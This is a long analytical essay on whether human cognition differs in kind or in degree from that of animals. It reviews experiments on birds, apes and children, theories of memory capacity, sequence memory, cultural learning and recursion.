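Researchers gave rooks a test more like that. Seven of eight learned to pull food away from a working trap when the tube also contained a harmless one. The researchers then combined two previously harmless traps and changed the apparatus so that one now caught the food. Only one rook, Guillem, solved these new versions. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton, who study crows and their relatives, thought Guillem understood the problem at once. Penn and colleagues emphasised the six that failed and a follow-up study in which no rook passed. Those six matter more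 for a claim about rooks in general, although Guillem's success matters more for the claim that no animal can do this.

The two sides also disagreed about scrub jays, which often move their hidden food if another bird saw them hide it. Emery and Clayton reported that only jays that had stolen food did this, and suggested that these birds expected other birds to steal too. Penn and colleagues replied that a jay could follow a rule such as "move the food if a competitor has faced it", with no idea of what the competitor knows. But that rule doesn't explain why only jays that had stolen food would follow it.

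### What the commentators replied

Several replies challenged the explanation based on variety. Irene Pepperberg cited her grey parrot, Alex, who could look at two objects he had never seen and name which attribute (colour, shape or material) was the same or different, or answer "none". With no further training, he also said "none" when she asked which of two equally large objects was bigger. He could not have known which attribute to name from overall variety alone, though he might have compared one attribute at a time. Penn and colleagues answered that a clear-cut grasp of whether things look alike is not uniquely human. This was a significant concession, because their original paper had used the sharp line people draw between "same" and "different" as evidence of a break between humans and other animals.

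Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming described rhesus monkeys that learned to tell "same" from "different" with displays of six items and still did so as the researchers gradually reduced the displays to two. The same monkeys failed at relational matching over thousands of trials, which is hard to explain if matching only requires an animal to judge variety. Penn and colleagues suggested that matching may require more computation or greater sensitivity. That is plausible, since the animal has to judge three displays and apply a rule to the results. But then success at the simpler task doesn't predict success at matching, so variety can't be the whole explanation.

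The psychologists Gentner and Christie argued that variety is no help when a display has only two items. Penn and colleagues pointed out that AA still has an entropy of 0 and AB an entropy of 1. But if animals can always solve relational matching by judging variety, their success at it can't show that they understand relations. The same is true of people's success, so evidence that animals or people understand relations has to come from other tasks.

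Louis Herman and his colleagues reported a success with dolphins that had nothing to do with variety. Their dolphins knew one sign for doing something in unison and another for doing anything they liked. When two dolphins saw both signs in sequence, they swam together and performed the same self-chosen action in close synchrony. In one formal test, a pair produced 79 different actions, 23 of which had no sign of their own. On video, one dolphin sometimes lagged slightly, but neither consistently led. The dolphins had combined two learned ideas to do something that neither sign specified alone. This is impressive flexibility, though the task doesn't require them to match roles between different situations.

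Other commentators doubted that failure shows a difference in kind. Elizabeth Hallinan and Valerie Kuhlmeier compared chimpanzees with children on a task in which children had to find an object in a room after seeing where a miniature of it was hidden in a scale model. Children under three have difficulty with this, three-year-olds succeed if the hiding places look different, and five-year-olds succeed even if the places look the same. Six of seven chimpanzees did better than chance when the places looked different, and two did when only position could guide them. The chimpanzees therefore did roughly as well as three-year-olds, and few people would say that a child of three has a different kind of mind from a child of five. Penn and colleagues noted that the real hiding places never moved, so the two successful chimpanzees could have memorised which spot in the model went with which spot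 outside.

The philosophers Michael Tetzlaff and Peter Carruthers thought there might be several uniquely human mechanisms instead of one. Working out what someone believes, for example, doesn't seem to involve comparing one relation with another. If they are right, experiments with pairs of icons provide little evidence about whether apes understand beliefs, and each supposed difference needs its own test.

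### Later tests

In 2015 Anna Smirnova and her colleagues reported on two hooded crows that had learned only to match identical items, such as cards of the same colour. When the researchers gave them relational matching with pairs, the crows chose correctly well above chance without any training on the task, so training can't have taught them a rule about relations between pairs. The explanation based on variety is still possible, but only barely, because a crow could have extended matching from colours to amounts of variety. But a crow that did this without training would already be matching displays by an abstract property.

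In 2021, Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Stanislas Dehaene, Fagot and their colleagues compared people and baboons on geometry. Each display had six four-sided shapes, one of which differed slightly because the researchers had moved one of its corners. They always moved the corner by the same amount, so the odd shape should have been about equally easy to find whether the others were squares or irregular. But people found it much more easily when the other shapes had right angles, parallel sides or symmetry. This was true of French adults, kindergarten children and Himba adults in Namibia who had not been to school. Baboons showed no such effect, even after long training. An artificial neural network built to recognise images predicted the baboons' results, but predicting the human results required a model that described the shapes with symbols, such as whether two sides were parallel.

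The simpler explanation fit the baboons' results but not people's, as Penn and colleagues would have expected. The design was strong because both species could do the task, so the result doesn't depend on the animals failing.

In 2025, however, Philipp Schmidbauer, Andreas Nieder and a colleague reported that two carrion crows also did better with regular shapes. The crows had learned to pick out the odd item using other kinds of shape, and the advantage appeared as soon as they saw four-sided ones. The effect is not unique to humans, and it may have evolved separately in crows, since people are much more closely related to baboons than to crows. A simpler possible explanation is that a crow's visual system responds strongly to right angles and symmetry without describing them in symbols. If so, the same explanation might also account for the effect in people.

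Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and their colleagues tested apes' understanding of beliefs in 2016. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched films while a camera tracked their eyes. In one film, a man saw someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While the man was away, the costumed figure moved to the other haystack and then left. When the man came back to search, 30 apes looked at either haystack as he approached, and 20 of them looked first at the one where he would wrongly expect to find the figure. In a second film, about a hidden stone, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the place where the man would wrongly expect it to be. If the apes had looked at random, results at least this strong would occur about 5% of the time for the first film and less than 1% for the second.

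The object was gone, so the apes could not have been looking at its real location. But they could have been using the rule "people search where they last saw a thing", which doesn't involve beliefs. In 2019 Kano and his colleagues tested this with a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Some apes had learned up close that they could see through it, and others that they could not. All the apes then watched a film in which a man stood behind such a barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque expected him to search where the object had been.

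The man's behaviour gave both groups the same cues, so the apes must have used their own experience to judge what he could see. They may still have followed the rule about where he last saw the object, but to apply it they had to work out what he saw. The result doesn't show that apes reason about beliefs as adult humans do, because they might have learned only that nobody can see through that particular barrier.

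### What would count for and against

Penn and colleagues describe results that would count against their view. In one experiment, hooded crows learned to choose between coloured cards. Each card had a circle on its underside, and the circles became smaller from card A to card E. The crows then preferred B to D, though they had never seen the two together. But they might have built up this preference without understanding that circle size determined the order. A researcher could test this by showing a crow the circle under a new card, X, and then letting it choose between X and each of the old cards. A crow that understood the order could choose correctly the first time. Luck would produce at least nine correct choices in ten such first trials only about 1% of the time. In the scale-model test, researchers could move the hiding places before every trial.

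If animals of even one species passed tests like these, and other laboratories replicated the result, the claim that only people can reason this way would be false. Penn and colleagues could still defend a narrower claim, because success on one task would not show that animals do everything people do with roles and analogies.

Evidence for a difference in kind would have to show animals failing in a way that a simpler mechanism predicts. It would also have to show them passing a matched test that makes the same demands on eyesight, patience and memory but can be solved by appearance. Without the matched test, a failure might only show that the task overloaded the animal's memory. The people in the comparison should get no spoken instructions. Ideally, the test would include several species and some individuals raised with plenty of varied experience.

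Even then, it would be hard to prove that an ability is absent. If one crow in ten can solve a certain problem, a study of two crows has an 81% chance of including none that can, and a study of 20 has a 12% chance. Several of the best-known experiments tested only two animals. Penn and colleagues wrote that there is "compelling evidence of an absence" of this kind of reasoning in animals. That fairly describes how two baboons judged pairs of pictures, but it is much too strong as a claim about every living species, because most have never been tested.

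A critic can also invent a new rule to explain each new success. Some of these rules are right, as the baboons' mistakes showed. But unless the critic states the rule before the next experiment, the claim of a difference in kind becomes as hard to refute as Macphail's null hypothesis.

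## How to tell whether greater memory capacity explains the gap

An animal may fail a test of abstract relations because it cannot keep enough of the test in mind at once. If that is usually why animals fail, a greater capacity for ordinary memory might be enough to explain human analogy and grammar, without a special mechanism.

Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), argue that a single inherited increase in information capacity produced everything that seems special about human thought. They use the term to mean how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. This includes not only memory but also how fast an animal learns and how well its memory, attention and reasoning share results.

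They reject what they call "silver bullet" theories, which trace human intelligence to one new ability, such as grammar, understanding other minds or, for Penn and colleagues, reasoning about relations. They object that researchers tend to pick the ability they study, and that explaining grammar does little to explain tool use. People also outperform other primates on dull memory tasks that seem to need none of these abilities.

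In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon takes the threshold reading of "kind", saying that Darwin was right about degree but that "those differences in degree lead to differences in the kind".

### Partial success

Cantlon and Piantadosi make three predictions. Other species should have some success at every ability supposedly unique to humans. People should do better than other species even on very simple tasks. And a small increase in capacity should sometimes make a new kind of task possible.

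There is plenty of evidence for the first. Chimpanzees use around 20 kinds of tool. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only children of three and four learned the third. In another, researchers taught a young bonobo and a child to communicate with a keyboard of symbols. The bonobo could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", which takes some grasp of word order. But it had trouble with sentences like "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which have simple grammar but more to remember. Over nine months, the bonobo's utterances stayed at an average of 1.15 meaningful units, while the child's grew from 1.91 to 3.19.

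The sentence about the peas is good evidence for a limit on memory. The rest supports the theory only weakly, because most rival theories also allow animals some success. Penn and colleagues, for example, accept that animals learn many relations they can perceive.

### Learning speed, pictures and neurons

The second prediction is easier to test with numbers. In an oddity task, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the one that differs from the other two. Cantlon and Piantadosi give these averages from experiments of this kind:

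| Group | Trials needed to reach 90% correct |
|---|---|
| Children aged 6 | 96 |
| Children aged 3 to 5 | 203 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Monkeys | 3,508 |

Cats and raccoons still performed at chance after 4,800 trials. Cantlon and Piantadosi say the younger children needed a fifth as many trials as the chimpanzees, but by these figures they needed about an eleventh.

Since the objects are arbitrary, a specialised instinct is unlikely to help. But a four-year-old has probably played sorting games and knows that adults set puzzles with right answers. Thomas's warning about counting trials also applies here, because an animal can be slow for many reasons besides a small memory.

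People can learn to recognise more than 2,500 new pictures in about five hours, whereas pigeons needed 700 sessions to learn about 1,000, and baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000. But the tasks differed. The people saw each picture once and later had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. The pigeons and baboons had to learn whether to respond on the left or the right for each picture, which is much harder because nothing in the picture indicates the answer. Comparing pigeons with baboons is fairer because their tasks were alike, and the baboons' advantage may be larger than these figures suggest, since the pigeons had reached their limit and the baboons had not.

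Memory also fades at different speeds in different species. When tested on whether a picture had appeared in a list they had just seen, pigeons forgot about three times as fast as monkeys, and monkeys about three times as fast as people.

Cantlon and Piantadosi think that neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, are the biological basis of capacity. Genes largely fix how many of these neurons a species has before birth, and human embryos go on producing them for longer than those of other primates. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counts neurons by turning brain tissue into a uniform liquid, finds about 16 billion in the human cortex and about 1.7 billion in a rhesus monkey's, and estimates about 6 billion for a chimpanzee. An African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's but has only about 5.6 billion cortical neurons.

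These counts put people ahead of the other primates, but they don't predict learning speed very well. Chimpanzees have more than three times as many cortical neurons as rhesus monkeys, and learned the oddity rule about 1.6 times as fast as the monkeys in the table. Children have less than three times as many as chimpanzees, but learned about 11 times as fast. Either the benefit of extra neurons rises steeply somewhere between chimpanzees and people, or something else helped the children. A high count alone may not be enough, since a separate 2014 study, using a different method, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion cortical neurons.

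### What a small memory cannot find

The third prediction matters most because it is supposed to explain how a difference of degree becomes a difference in kind. Cantlon and Piantadosi give the example of the sequence ABAB. A learner that can hold only three items in memory cannot discover that AB repeats, because neither AB nor ABA contains the full repetition.

That is true if the learner sees four letters once and looks for a rule that describes all of them. But a learner watching a long run of ABABAB needs much less memory, because it only has to notice that B follows A and A follows B.

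The pattern ABBA is a better example. Anyone who understands it should accept CDDC as another case and reject CDDE. A learner that keeps only the latest three letters ends with DDC in one case and DDE in the other, and both are a pair followed by a different letter. To tell which sequence fits the pattern, it needs the first letter, which it has lost.

Cantlon and Piantadosi develop the idea with a computer model that learns by writing short programs. Given abbabbabb, it can pair b with b, pair a with the result, and repeat abb three times. As a simplified illustration, suppose every letter, number and command counts as one unit. The program contains one "repeat", two "pairs", three letters and the number 3, which makes 7 units, while the sequence itself is 9 units long. Because the program is shorter, the learner adopts it as a rule and can continue the sequence. For a learner that could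 hold only the first six letters, the letters would take up 6 units and the rule 7, so it would memorise the letters and be unable to predict what comes next.

Cantlon and Piantadosi compared sequences with the shortest programs that produce them and found that short sequences generally had no program shorter than themselves. Rules became worthwhile only when the learner could use more than four or five items. With fewer items, even an ideal learner would find very little structure in the world.

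However, the model starts out with commands for repeating, reversing and combining things, and for applying a rule to its own output. A learner without a command for repetition would have to spell out abbabbabb letter by letter, and more memory would only let it store a longer list. More memory can help a learner find a pattern, but only if the learner can already represent patterns of that kind. Penn and colleagues could therefore accept everything the model does and reply that other animals lack the commands.

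Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite theorems showing that a computer can recognise only simple patterns, such as alternating As and Bs, if its memory grows too slowly as its input gets longer. With enough extra memory, it can also recognise any number of As followed by the same number of Bs, which requires keeping count. But these theorems are about inputs that can grow without limit, and every brain has a fixed size, so strictly speaking they don't distinguish people from monkeys.

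### How errors multiply

Capacity could also produce an apparent difference in kind in a simpler way. In a made-up example, two agents attempt tasks in which every step has to go right. One gets each step right 95% of the time and the other 70%.

| Steps in the task | Success at 95% per step | Success at 70% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% |
| 3 | 86% | 34% |
| 4 | 81% | 24% |
| 10 | 60% | 3% |

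The second agent is clearly worse at a single step but obviously has the ability. It almost never completes the ten-step task. A researcher who gave it 20 tries at that task would have a 56% chance of seeing no successes, and might well report that it lacked the ability.

To avoid this mistake, the researcher can test shorter versions of the task. An agent that succeeds 34% of the time with three steps should succeed about 24% of the time with four. If it fails all 50 attempts at four steps, which would happen by chance about once in a million times, the agent can't handle something about the fourth step. This assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that the agent can't go back and correct them.

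Baboons seem to have a gradual limit of this kind when they have to touch places on a screen in the order they lit up. They did reliably better than chance with three or four places, and people did so with up to six.

### Whether animals remember order

According to a rival theory, animals differ from humans in how they store sequences. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, collected 108 experiments in which birds and mammals of 14 species had to tell short sequences apart, for example by responding to a red light followed by a green one but not to the reverse order. They left out skills for which a species has a special adaptation, such as a songbird's memory for song.

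Animals are surprisingly slow to learn to tell sequences of stimuli apart. Rats can learn to distinguish two single stimuli in 10 to 50 trials, but may need thousands to distinguish two sequences. In one experiment, pigeons took 1,000 trials per sequence to reach 85% accuracy at picking out the sequence AB from AA, BA and BB. People tested by Ghirlanda and colleagues on the same task passed 95% within 25 trials per sequence.

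Ghirlanda and colleagues think that animals don't record the order of stimuli. Each stimulus leaves a trace that grows while the stimulus is present and fades afterwards, and the animal responds to the strengths of the traces. Suppose that a trace closes 80% of the gap to its maximum of 1 whenever its stimulus appears, and loses half its strength whenever the other stimulus appears. The table shows the strengths of the two traces at the end of each sequence, and how far each result is from the result for AB when the two strengths are plotted as a point on a graph.

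| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| BA | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| AA | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 |

An animal with this kind of memory should find AB hardest to tell from BB and easiest to tell from AA. Pigeons and dogs show this order of difficulty. An animal that remembered what came first and what came second would find AA and BB equally easy to tell from AB, since each differs from AB in one position.

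The model also explains some odd mistakes. Zebra finches that had learned to respond to ABA but not to BAA treated BABA like ABA and BBAA like BAA, as if the first sound had faded. Pigeons learned to tell BAB from AAA with 95% accuracy in about 300 trials, but hardly improved at telling BAB from AAB in about 2,000 trials. Cantlon and Piantadosi conflate these two results, as though the pigeons had learned one task and then stopped improving. Across 68 sets of results, the model's predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points.

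These results are hard to reconcile with the capacity theory. Two items should fit easily into the memory of a pigeon or a dog, so limited capacity does not explain why AB and BB are so hard to tell apart. Ghirlanda and colleagues also found no significant difference between animal species in how fast they learned, whereas monkeys should learn faster than pigeons if the capacity theory is right. But they had few results from monkeys and none from apes.

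In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (2023), people and bonobos had to tell blue then yellow from the other three two-item sequences of those colours. Five people averaged 79% correct after about 22 trials. Bonobos had still not learned the task after an average of 2,370 trials.

Apes can learn to perform actions in order, but this may not require the same kind of memory as perceiving a sequence, so *Sequences and animal intelligence* (2025) distinguishes the two. In *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?* (2026), researchers taught two macaques and a bonobo to select rounded, squared and pointed shapes in that order. They found no evidence that the animals could then use the order to identify an ambiguous shape.

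The trace model has weaknesses too. Ghirlanda and colleagues chose new rates of growth and fading for each experiment, which made a close fit easier to get. Watanabe and Tsuji (2026), in *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task*, object that nobody compared the model with explicit rivals. They point to an earlier experiment in which budgerigars learned to tell sound patterns like ABA from patterns like AAB. Five of the six birds could then distinguish the patterns in completely new sounds the first time they heard them. Traces of particular sounds can't easily explain that, and Ghirlanda and colleagues' 2017 analysis included only an earlier stage of the experiment.

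Watanabe and Tsuji tried the same patterns with pictures. Two of their four budgerigars failed the basic training after more than 10,000 trials, and the only one to complete the experiment could not apply the pattern to new pictures. Eight of ten people learned the pattern in an average of 28.5 trials and then made no mistakes with new pictures. Budgerigars may therefore have a talent for order limited to sounds, which we would not expect if a general capacity or a simple trace explained their ability.

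### The towel and the tube

Animals may also be able to remember order but not realise that it matters. Reindl, Seed and colleagues tested this in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (2025), using a task in which order had an obvious physical effect.

An experimenter put two things, one after the other, into an opaque tube on top of a box. Each was either a balled-up paper towel or a reward. If the towel went in first and the reward second, the towel blocked the tube and held the reward inside. After any other sequence, the tube contained no reward. The participant then chose either the tube or a green box that always held something less valuable. In the causal version, the experimenter tipped out the tube if the participant chose it. In the other version, the same sequence earned the reward, but the reward came from a separate box, so nothing physical connected it to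 the sequence.

Adults chose correctly on 81% of trials in the causal version and 69% in the version without a causal connection. Children aged 3 to 11 scored 78% and 52%, where guessing would give about 50%. Children's scores in the causal version rose between ages three and six and then stayed high, while in the other version ten-year-olds did no better than three-year-olds. The causal connection made a clear difference for children aged four to ten, but not for three-year-olds or 11-year-olds. These results, from 77 adults and 239 children, are good evidence that people find order much easier to use when they can see why it matters.

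The evidence from apes is much more limited. Three chimpanzees completed the 300 test trials that Reindl and colleagues had planned for the causal version, and none passed within those trials, though one, Masindi, passed after 324. Two chimpanzees started the test in the other version, but neither finished it, so we can't tell whether the causal connection helped. None of the monkeys reached the test. Reindl and colleagues note that the monkeys may have found it hard not to point at food they had just seen, even when it had fallen out of reach.

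The bonobos had already failed in far more trials than Masindi needed, but she was one chimpanzee doing a different task. She may not have remembered the order of the two events either, because she could get the reward by remembering a single fact. Once the towel was in the tube, she only had to remember that the tube was blocked, and when the reward followed she could conclude that it was still there.

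Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) reply in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* that monkeys and apes struggled yet again while people learned much faster. This exaggerates how well the people did. Only 3 of the 39 adults in the causal version met the strict standard for success within their 12 trials, and nobody tested them for longer. But Lind and colleagues also propose a better test, comparing how hard it is to tell AB from A, from BA and from B. The three should get harder in that order if the learner relies on fading memory traces, but should be about equally hard if it has a true memory for order.

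### Whether capacity is a cause or a result

Even if people have more capacity than animals, the difference may result from what people have learned. The digits 149210661815 are too many for most people to remember at a glance. Someone who knows some European history can remember them as three dates, 1492, 1066 and 1815. That person would score higher on a memory test even though their brain hasn't grown.

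Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that language increases capacity once a child learns it, which makes capacity hard to measure. They think inherited capacity came first and language then amplified it. As evidence, they point out that children already have better self-control than other primates at two or three, and that neuron numbers are fixed before birth.

Two-year-olds already understand many words, however, so their self-control doesn't separate inheritance from learning. The timing of neuron growth is also a problem. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the view that an ape can do anything a child can until the child is about three. If so, a child has nearly all its extra neurons for years before they make much difference, and something else has to happen around age three. Maturing connections, accumulated knowledge and language are all candidates. The extra neurons may still be necessary, because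 apes given years of training with symbols do not catch up.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also report that the ability to relate several things at once accounts for 80% of the age-related variation in how well children of three to five understand false beliefs. This finding fits their theory, but children of that age are improving at almost everything, so the finding doesn't show that one improvement causes the other.

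### What could refute the capacity theory

A theory that predicts partial success everywhere is hard to refute, because its supporters can count an animal's success on a test as evidence of continuity and explain a failure by saying the test demanded too much memory capacity. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers have to measure capacity on one set of tasks and use the result to predict performance on another.

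In one study, researchers taught people and macaques sequences of symbols that fitted either a nested pattern, like brackets inside brackets, or a simple order. People preferred the nested pattern, and children were more likely to prefer it if they had better working memory, the ability to hold things in mind while using them. The macaques used the nested pattern only after extra training. Researchers have also reduced adults' available memory capacity by giving them something else to remember while they solved analogies. The adults then relied less on abstract relations and more on how the objects looked. If people under enough memory load made the same mistakes as baboons, that would be strong evidence that capacity explains those mistakes.

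The geometry experiment, in which regular shapes helped people but not baboons, is evidence against the idea that greater memory capacity explains the gap. All the shapes had four sides and stayed in view, so regular shapes required no less memory than irregular ones unless the viewer could describe the regular ones more briefly.

Ayumu, the chimpanzee who could remember the positions of five numerals after a glance, is also a problem for the theory. If learners needed only enough memory for four or five items to find abstract rules, he should have been able to find them. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that his memory works only for places on a screen, and that the rest of his mind cannot use what he remembers. That may be true, but then something other than the size of his memory limits him, and the theory needs a separate measure of how well the parts of a mind share information. Nobody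 yet has a measure that works for both chimpanzees and people.

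## How to separate individual ability from language and culture

Nearly every person who took the tests described so far had grown up among other people and learned a language from them. Some of their advantage over apes and crows may therefore come from what other people had taught them.

Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy considered a child born on a desert island and somehow kept alive to adulthood without meeting anyone. They thought it possible that this adult's cognitive skills would differ from those of other great apes "perhaps a little, but not very much". In *Unraveling the evolution of uniquely human cognition*, MacLean (2016) quotes this passage to argue that no single person invented calculus or satellite navigation from nothing.

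Nobody can run the experiment of raising a child alone on an island. Children found after years of isolation had usually suffered neglect or abuse as well. Comparing an isolated child with a normally raised ape is also slightly unfair, because apes raised alone grow up disturbed too. The fair comparison is with a chimpanzee raised alone on an island.

Even a clear result would be easy to misread. Suppose we could score four agents on some broad set of tasks, with these made-up results:

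| | Raised without human culture | Raised with human culture |
|---|---|---|
| Ape | 10 | 15 |
| Human | 12 | 100 |

A human mind adds 2 points on the island and 85 in a human home, while culture adds 5 points for the ape and 88 for the human. Most of the 90-point gap appears only when a human mind and a human culture are combined, so there is no single answer to how much of it lies in the individual mind. Even if Tomasello and Rakoczy are right about the island, human minds could still be very different from ape minds from birth. Tomasello seems to think they are, since he told Duke Magazine that "the special part of humans are the capacities we're born with".

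### One set of tests for apes and children

According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, people are born with special skills for learning from others, communicating with them and working out what they want. Children use these skills to absorb what their group knows, and most of their other abilities come from this learning. In *What Makes Human Cognition Unique?*, Tomasello and Rakoczy (2007) put the decisive step at about age one, when infants come to see other people as agents with intentions. About three years later, after a great deal of conversation, children come to understand beliefs.

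The hypothesis predicts that, at some age before schooling, children should be no better than apes at dealing with objects but already much better at dealing with people. If humans simply had more general intelligence, children should be ahead by a similar amount in both.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries or a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. Each participant was tested for three to five hours over several days. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses overall and on five of the tasks.

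| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Choosing the cup that rattles when shaken | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following a person's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Pointing to show where a reward is | 72 | 74 | 73 |

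The averages match the prediction, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes a similar result for bonobos. But the tie on physical tasks is less reliable than it looks. After correcting for guessing, which gives 50% with two cups, the children score 0.70 on the rattling cup task and the chimpanzees 0.22. The children also did better on two of the other three tasks about physical causes. Their average fell to the chimpanzees' level only because they did so badly on the stick task, which had a single trial. Without it, the children average about 80% on the causal tasks and the chimpanzees about 63%.

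Herrmann and colleagues noticed this pattern and offered another interpretation, that people may be better at understanding causes they cannot see, such as other people's intentions. Penn and colleagues hold a similar view.

The social average also depends heavily on one task, copying. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to about 20, which is still large. In their reply to critics, Herrmann and colleagues explain that children follow the demonstrator's exact method more often, while apes often prefer to solve the problem their own way. So an ape can fail to copy and still achieve its goal, if that goal is to get the food.

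De Waal, Boesch, Horner and Whiten (2008) objected in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* that a human gave the social cues, so only the children were learning from their own species. They added that the children sat with a parent and heard spoken instructions. Herrmann and colleagues answered that most of these differences would have affected the physical tasks as well, and that the one study to compare human and ape demonstrators had found no difference. They also pointed out that the children were shyer of the experimenters and the new objects than the apes were. This shows that the apes weren't nervous, but a relaxed ape can still find a human face hard to read. Tomasello and Call (2008) add that there is no evidence that captivity has made apes less capable than wild ones, which is a fair reply to worries about the apes' upbringing but not about the tester's species.

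Later results make it harder to say what the social tasks measure. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that ten more primate species and four parrot species have taken all or part of the battery. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 13 macaques and 5 baboons and found that chimpanzees did no better than the macaques on any social task. They warn that the tasks were designed around human skills and may hide differences between other species.

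Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, tested three species of lemur, which are more distantly related to humans than monkeys and apes are. The lemurs did worse than monkeys and apes on physical tasks but equally well on social ones. In one social task, a person tries and fails to get a reward out of one of two cups, and the animal then chooses a cup. Ring-tailed lemurs got 84% of these trials right, chimpanzees 59% and children 85%. Even mouse lemurs, whose brains are less than a two-hundredth the size of a chimpanzee's, got 71%. An animal can pass by picking the cup the person handled, so these scores are weak evidence that lemurs understand intentions better than chimpanzees do. In the copying task, no lemur copied the demonstrated solution, and this is still the task on which children differ most from every other primate tested.

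The battery also can't show that the children were born with their social skills. They had been talking for about a year, and adults had been showing them things for even longer. *Part I: Culture and the development of human cognition* describes the rival view of the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who thinks that culture built most of these skills. On her account, people inherit little for social learning beyond a tendency to pay attention to one another, and children learn how to learn from others much as they later learn to read. The scores in the table fit both views. To tell which is right, researchers would need to test infants, or children from societies where adults rarely teach.

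### How groups solve problems

People are less inventive on their own than their technology suggests. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, report that until age eight or nine, children asked to make a tool by themselves, such as a hook from a piece of wire, do no better than other flexible tool-using species. A crow has bent a wire into a hook. But two-year-olds quickly learn to use a tool by watching someone else.

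Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations. They call the network of people who share it a collective brain. Its rate of invention depends on how many people it contains, how well connected they are, how accurately they pass information on and how differently they think.

A larger population is more likely to have a given invention, even if its members are no better at inventing. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering how to make a fish hook, and everyone copies the discovery once it exists. After one generation, a band of 100 people has about a 10% chance of having hooks, while a population of 5,000 has a chance of more than 99%. A visitor might wrongly conclude that people in the larger group are cleverer.

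Henrich and Muthukrishna cite American records from 1880 to 1940 showing that more populous counties produced more patents per person, and more still if their inhabitants had diverse backgrounds. People with the same surname also patented more when they lived in more diverse counties. Inventive people may have moved to such places, so the researchers also examined immigration that depended on chance events, such as famines abroad and the routes of new railways.

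Too few connections between people can slow innovation, but so can connections that are too close, because everyone may adopt one solution and neglect the others. More than a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric. Then Ford's Model T beat them on price and range, and for about a century hardly anyone developed electric cars. A less connected population might have kept improving both kinds of car.

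Henrich and Muthukrishna go too far when they say that human brilliance does not come from innate brainpower. Wildebeest live in enormous herds and invent nothing, so a collective brain depends on its members' abilities as well as their number. In Henrich and Muthukrishna's own theory, human brains gained 56 billion neurons over about two million years because larger brains were better at learning from others. The inherited difference between humans and other animals is then in the ability to learn from others, as in the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

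In experiments where a demonstrator taps a box before raking out a reward, children tend to copy the useless tap and chimpanzees leave it out. The chimpanzees' response is better for that one box. But someone learning to process a poisonous root, or to use a tool whose workings are hidden, can't tell which steps matter and does well to copy all of them.

### Recursion

Language is the oldest proposed difference in kind between humans and animals. Laland and Seed note that apes, dolphins and parrots have learned to use signs or symbols for things they want, but mostly only one or two at a time. The longest recorded utterance of Nim, a chimpanzee taught to sign, had 16 signs, but it contained only five different ones (give, orange, me, eat and you), repeated in no clear order.

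In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that the only part of the language faculty unique to humans might be recursion, the ability to put a structure inside another of the same type. Here is an example:

- The dog barked.
- The dog that the cat scratched barked.
- The dog that the cat that the child fed scratched barked.

A single rule produces all three sentences. A noun can take a clause, and that clause can contain another noun with a clause of its own. The rule sets no limit on this nesting, so a finite grammar allows infinitely many sentences. Most people lose track at the third sentence, but Hauser and his colleagues would attribute this to the listener's limited memory, not to the rule. Recursion is therefore a claim about the range of sentences a grammar allows.

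Other linguists objected that much else in language seems to be unique to humans, including words. Daniel Everett has argued that Pirahã, an Amazonian language, has no recursive sentences, but his analysis is disputed. If he is right, people with fully human minds can speak a language that does not use recursion, though they might still be able to learn one that does.

Fitch and Hauser tested tamarin monkeys in 2004 with strings of two types of syllable. The monkeys noticed when a string broke an alternating pattern such as ABAB, but not when it broke a pattern such as AABB. People noticed both. AABB resembles the nested sentences above, which have two nouns followed by two verbs, but nothing in it pairs a particular A with a particular B. A listener could recognise it by counting, or by noticing that the sound changes only once. Starlings learned to tell such patterns apart in 2006, but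 neither their success nor the tamarins' failure is good evidence about whether a species can process recursion.

Brackets make a better test because each one has a partner. The macaques that needed extra training to use a nested order in the experiment mentioned earlier first learned to touch four brackets in an order such as { ( ) }. They then saw new combinations of brackets in random positions. In 2022 Diana Liao, Andreas Nieder and their colleagues gave the task to two crows, which produced nested orders on about 40% of trials without the extra training.

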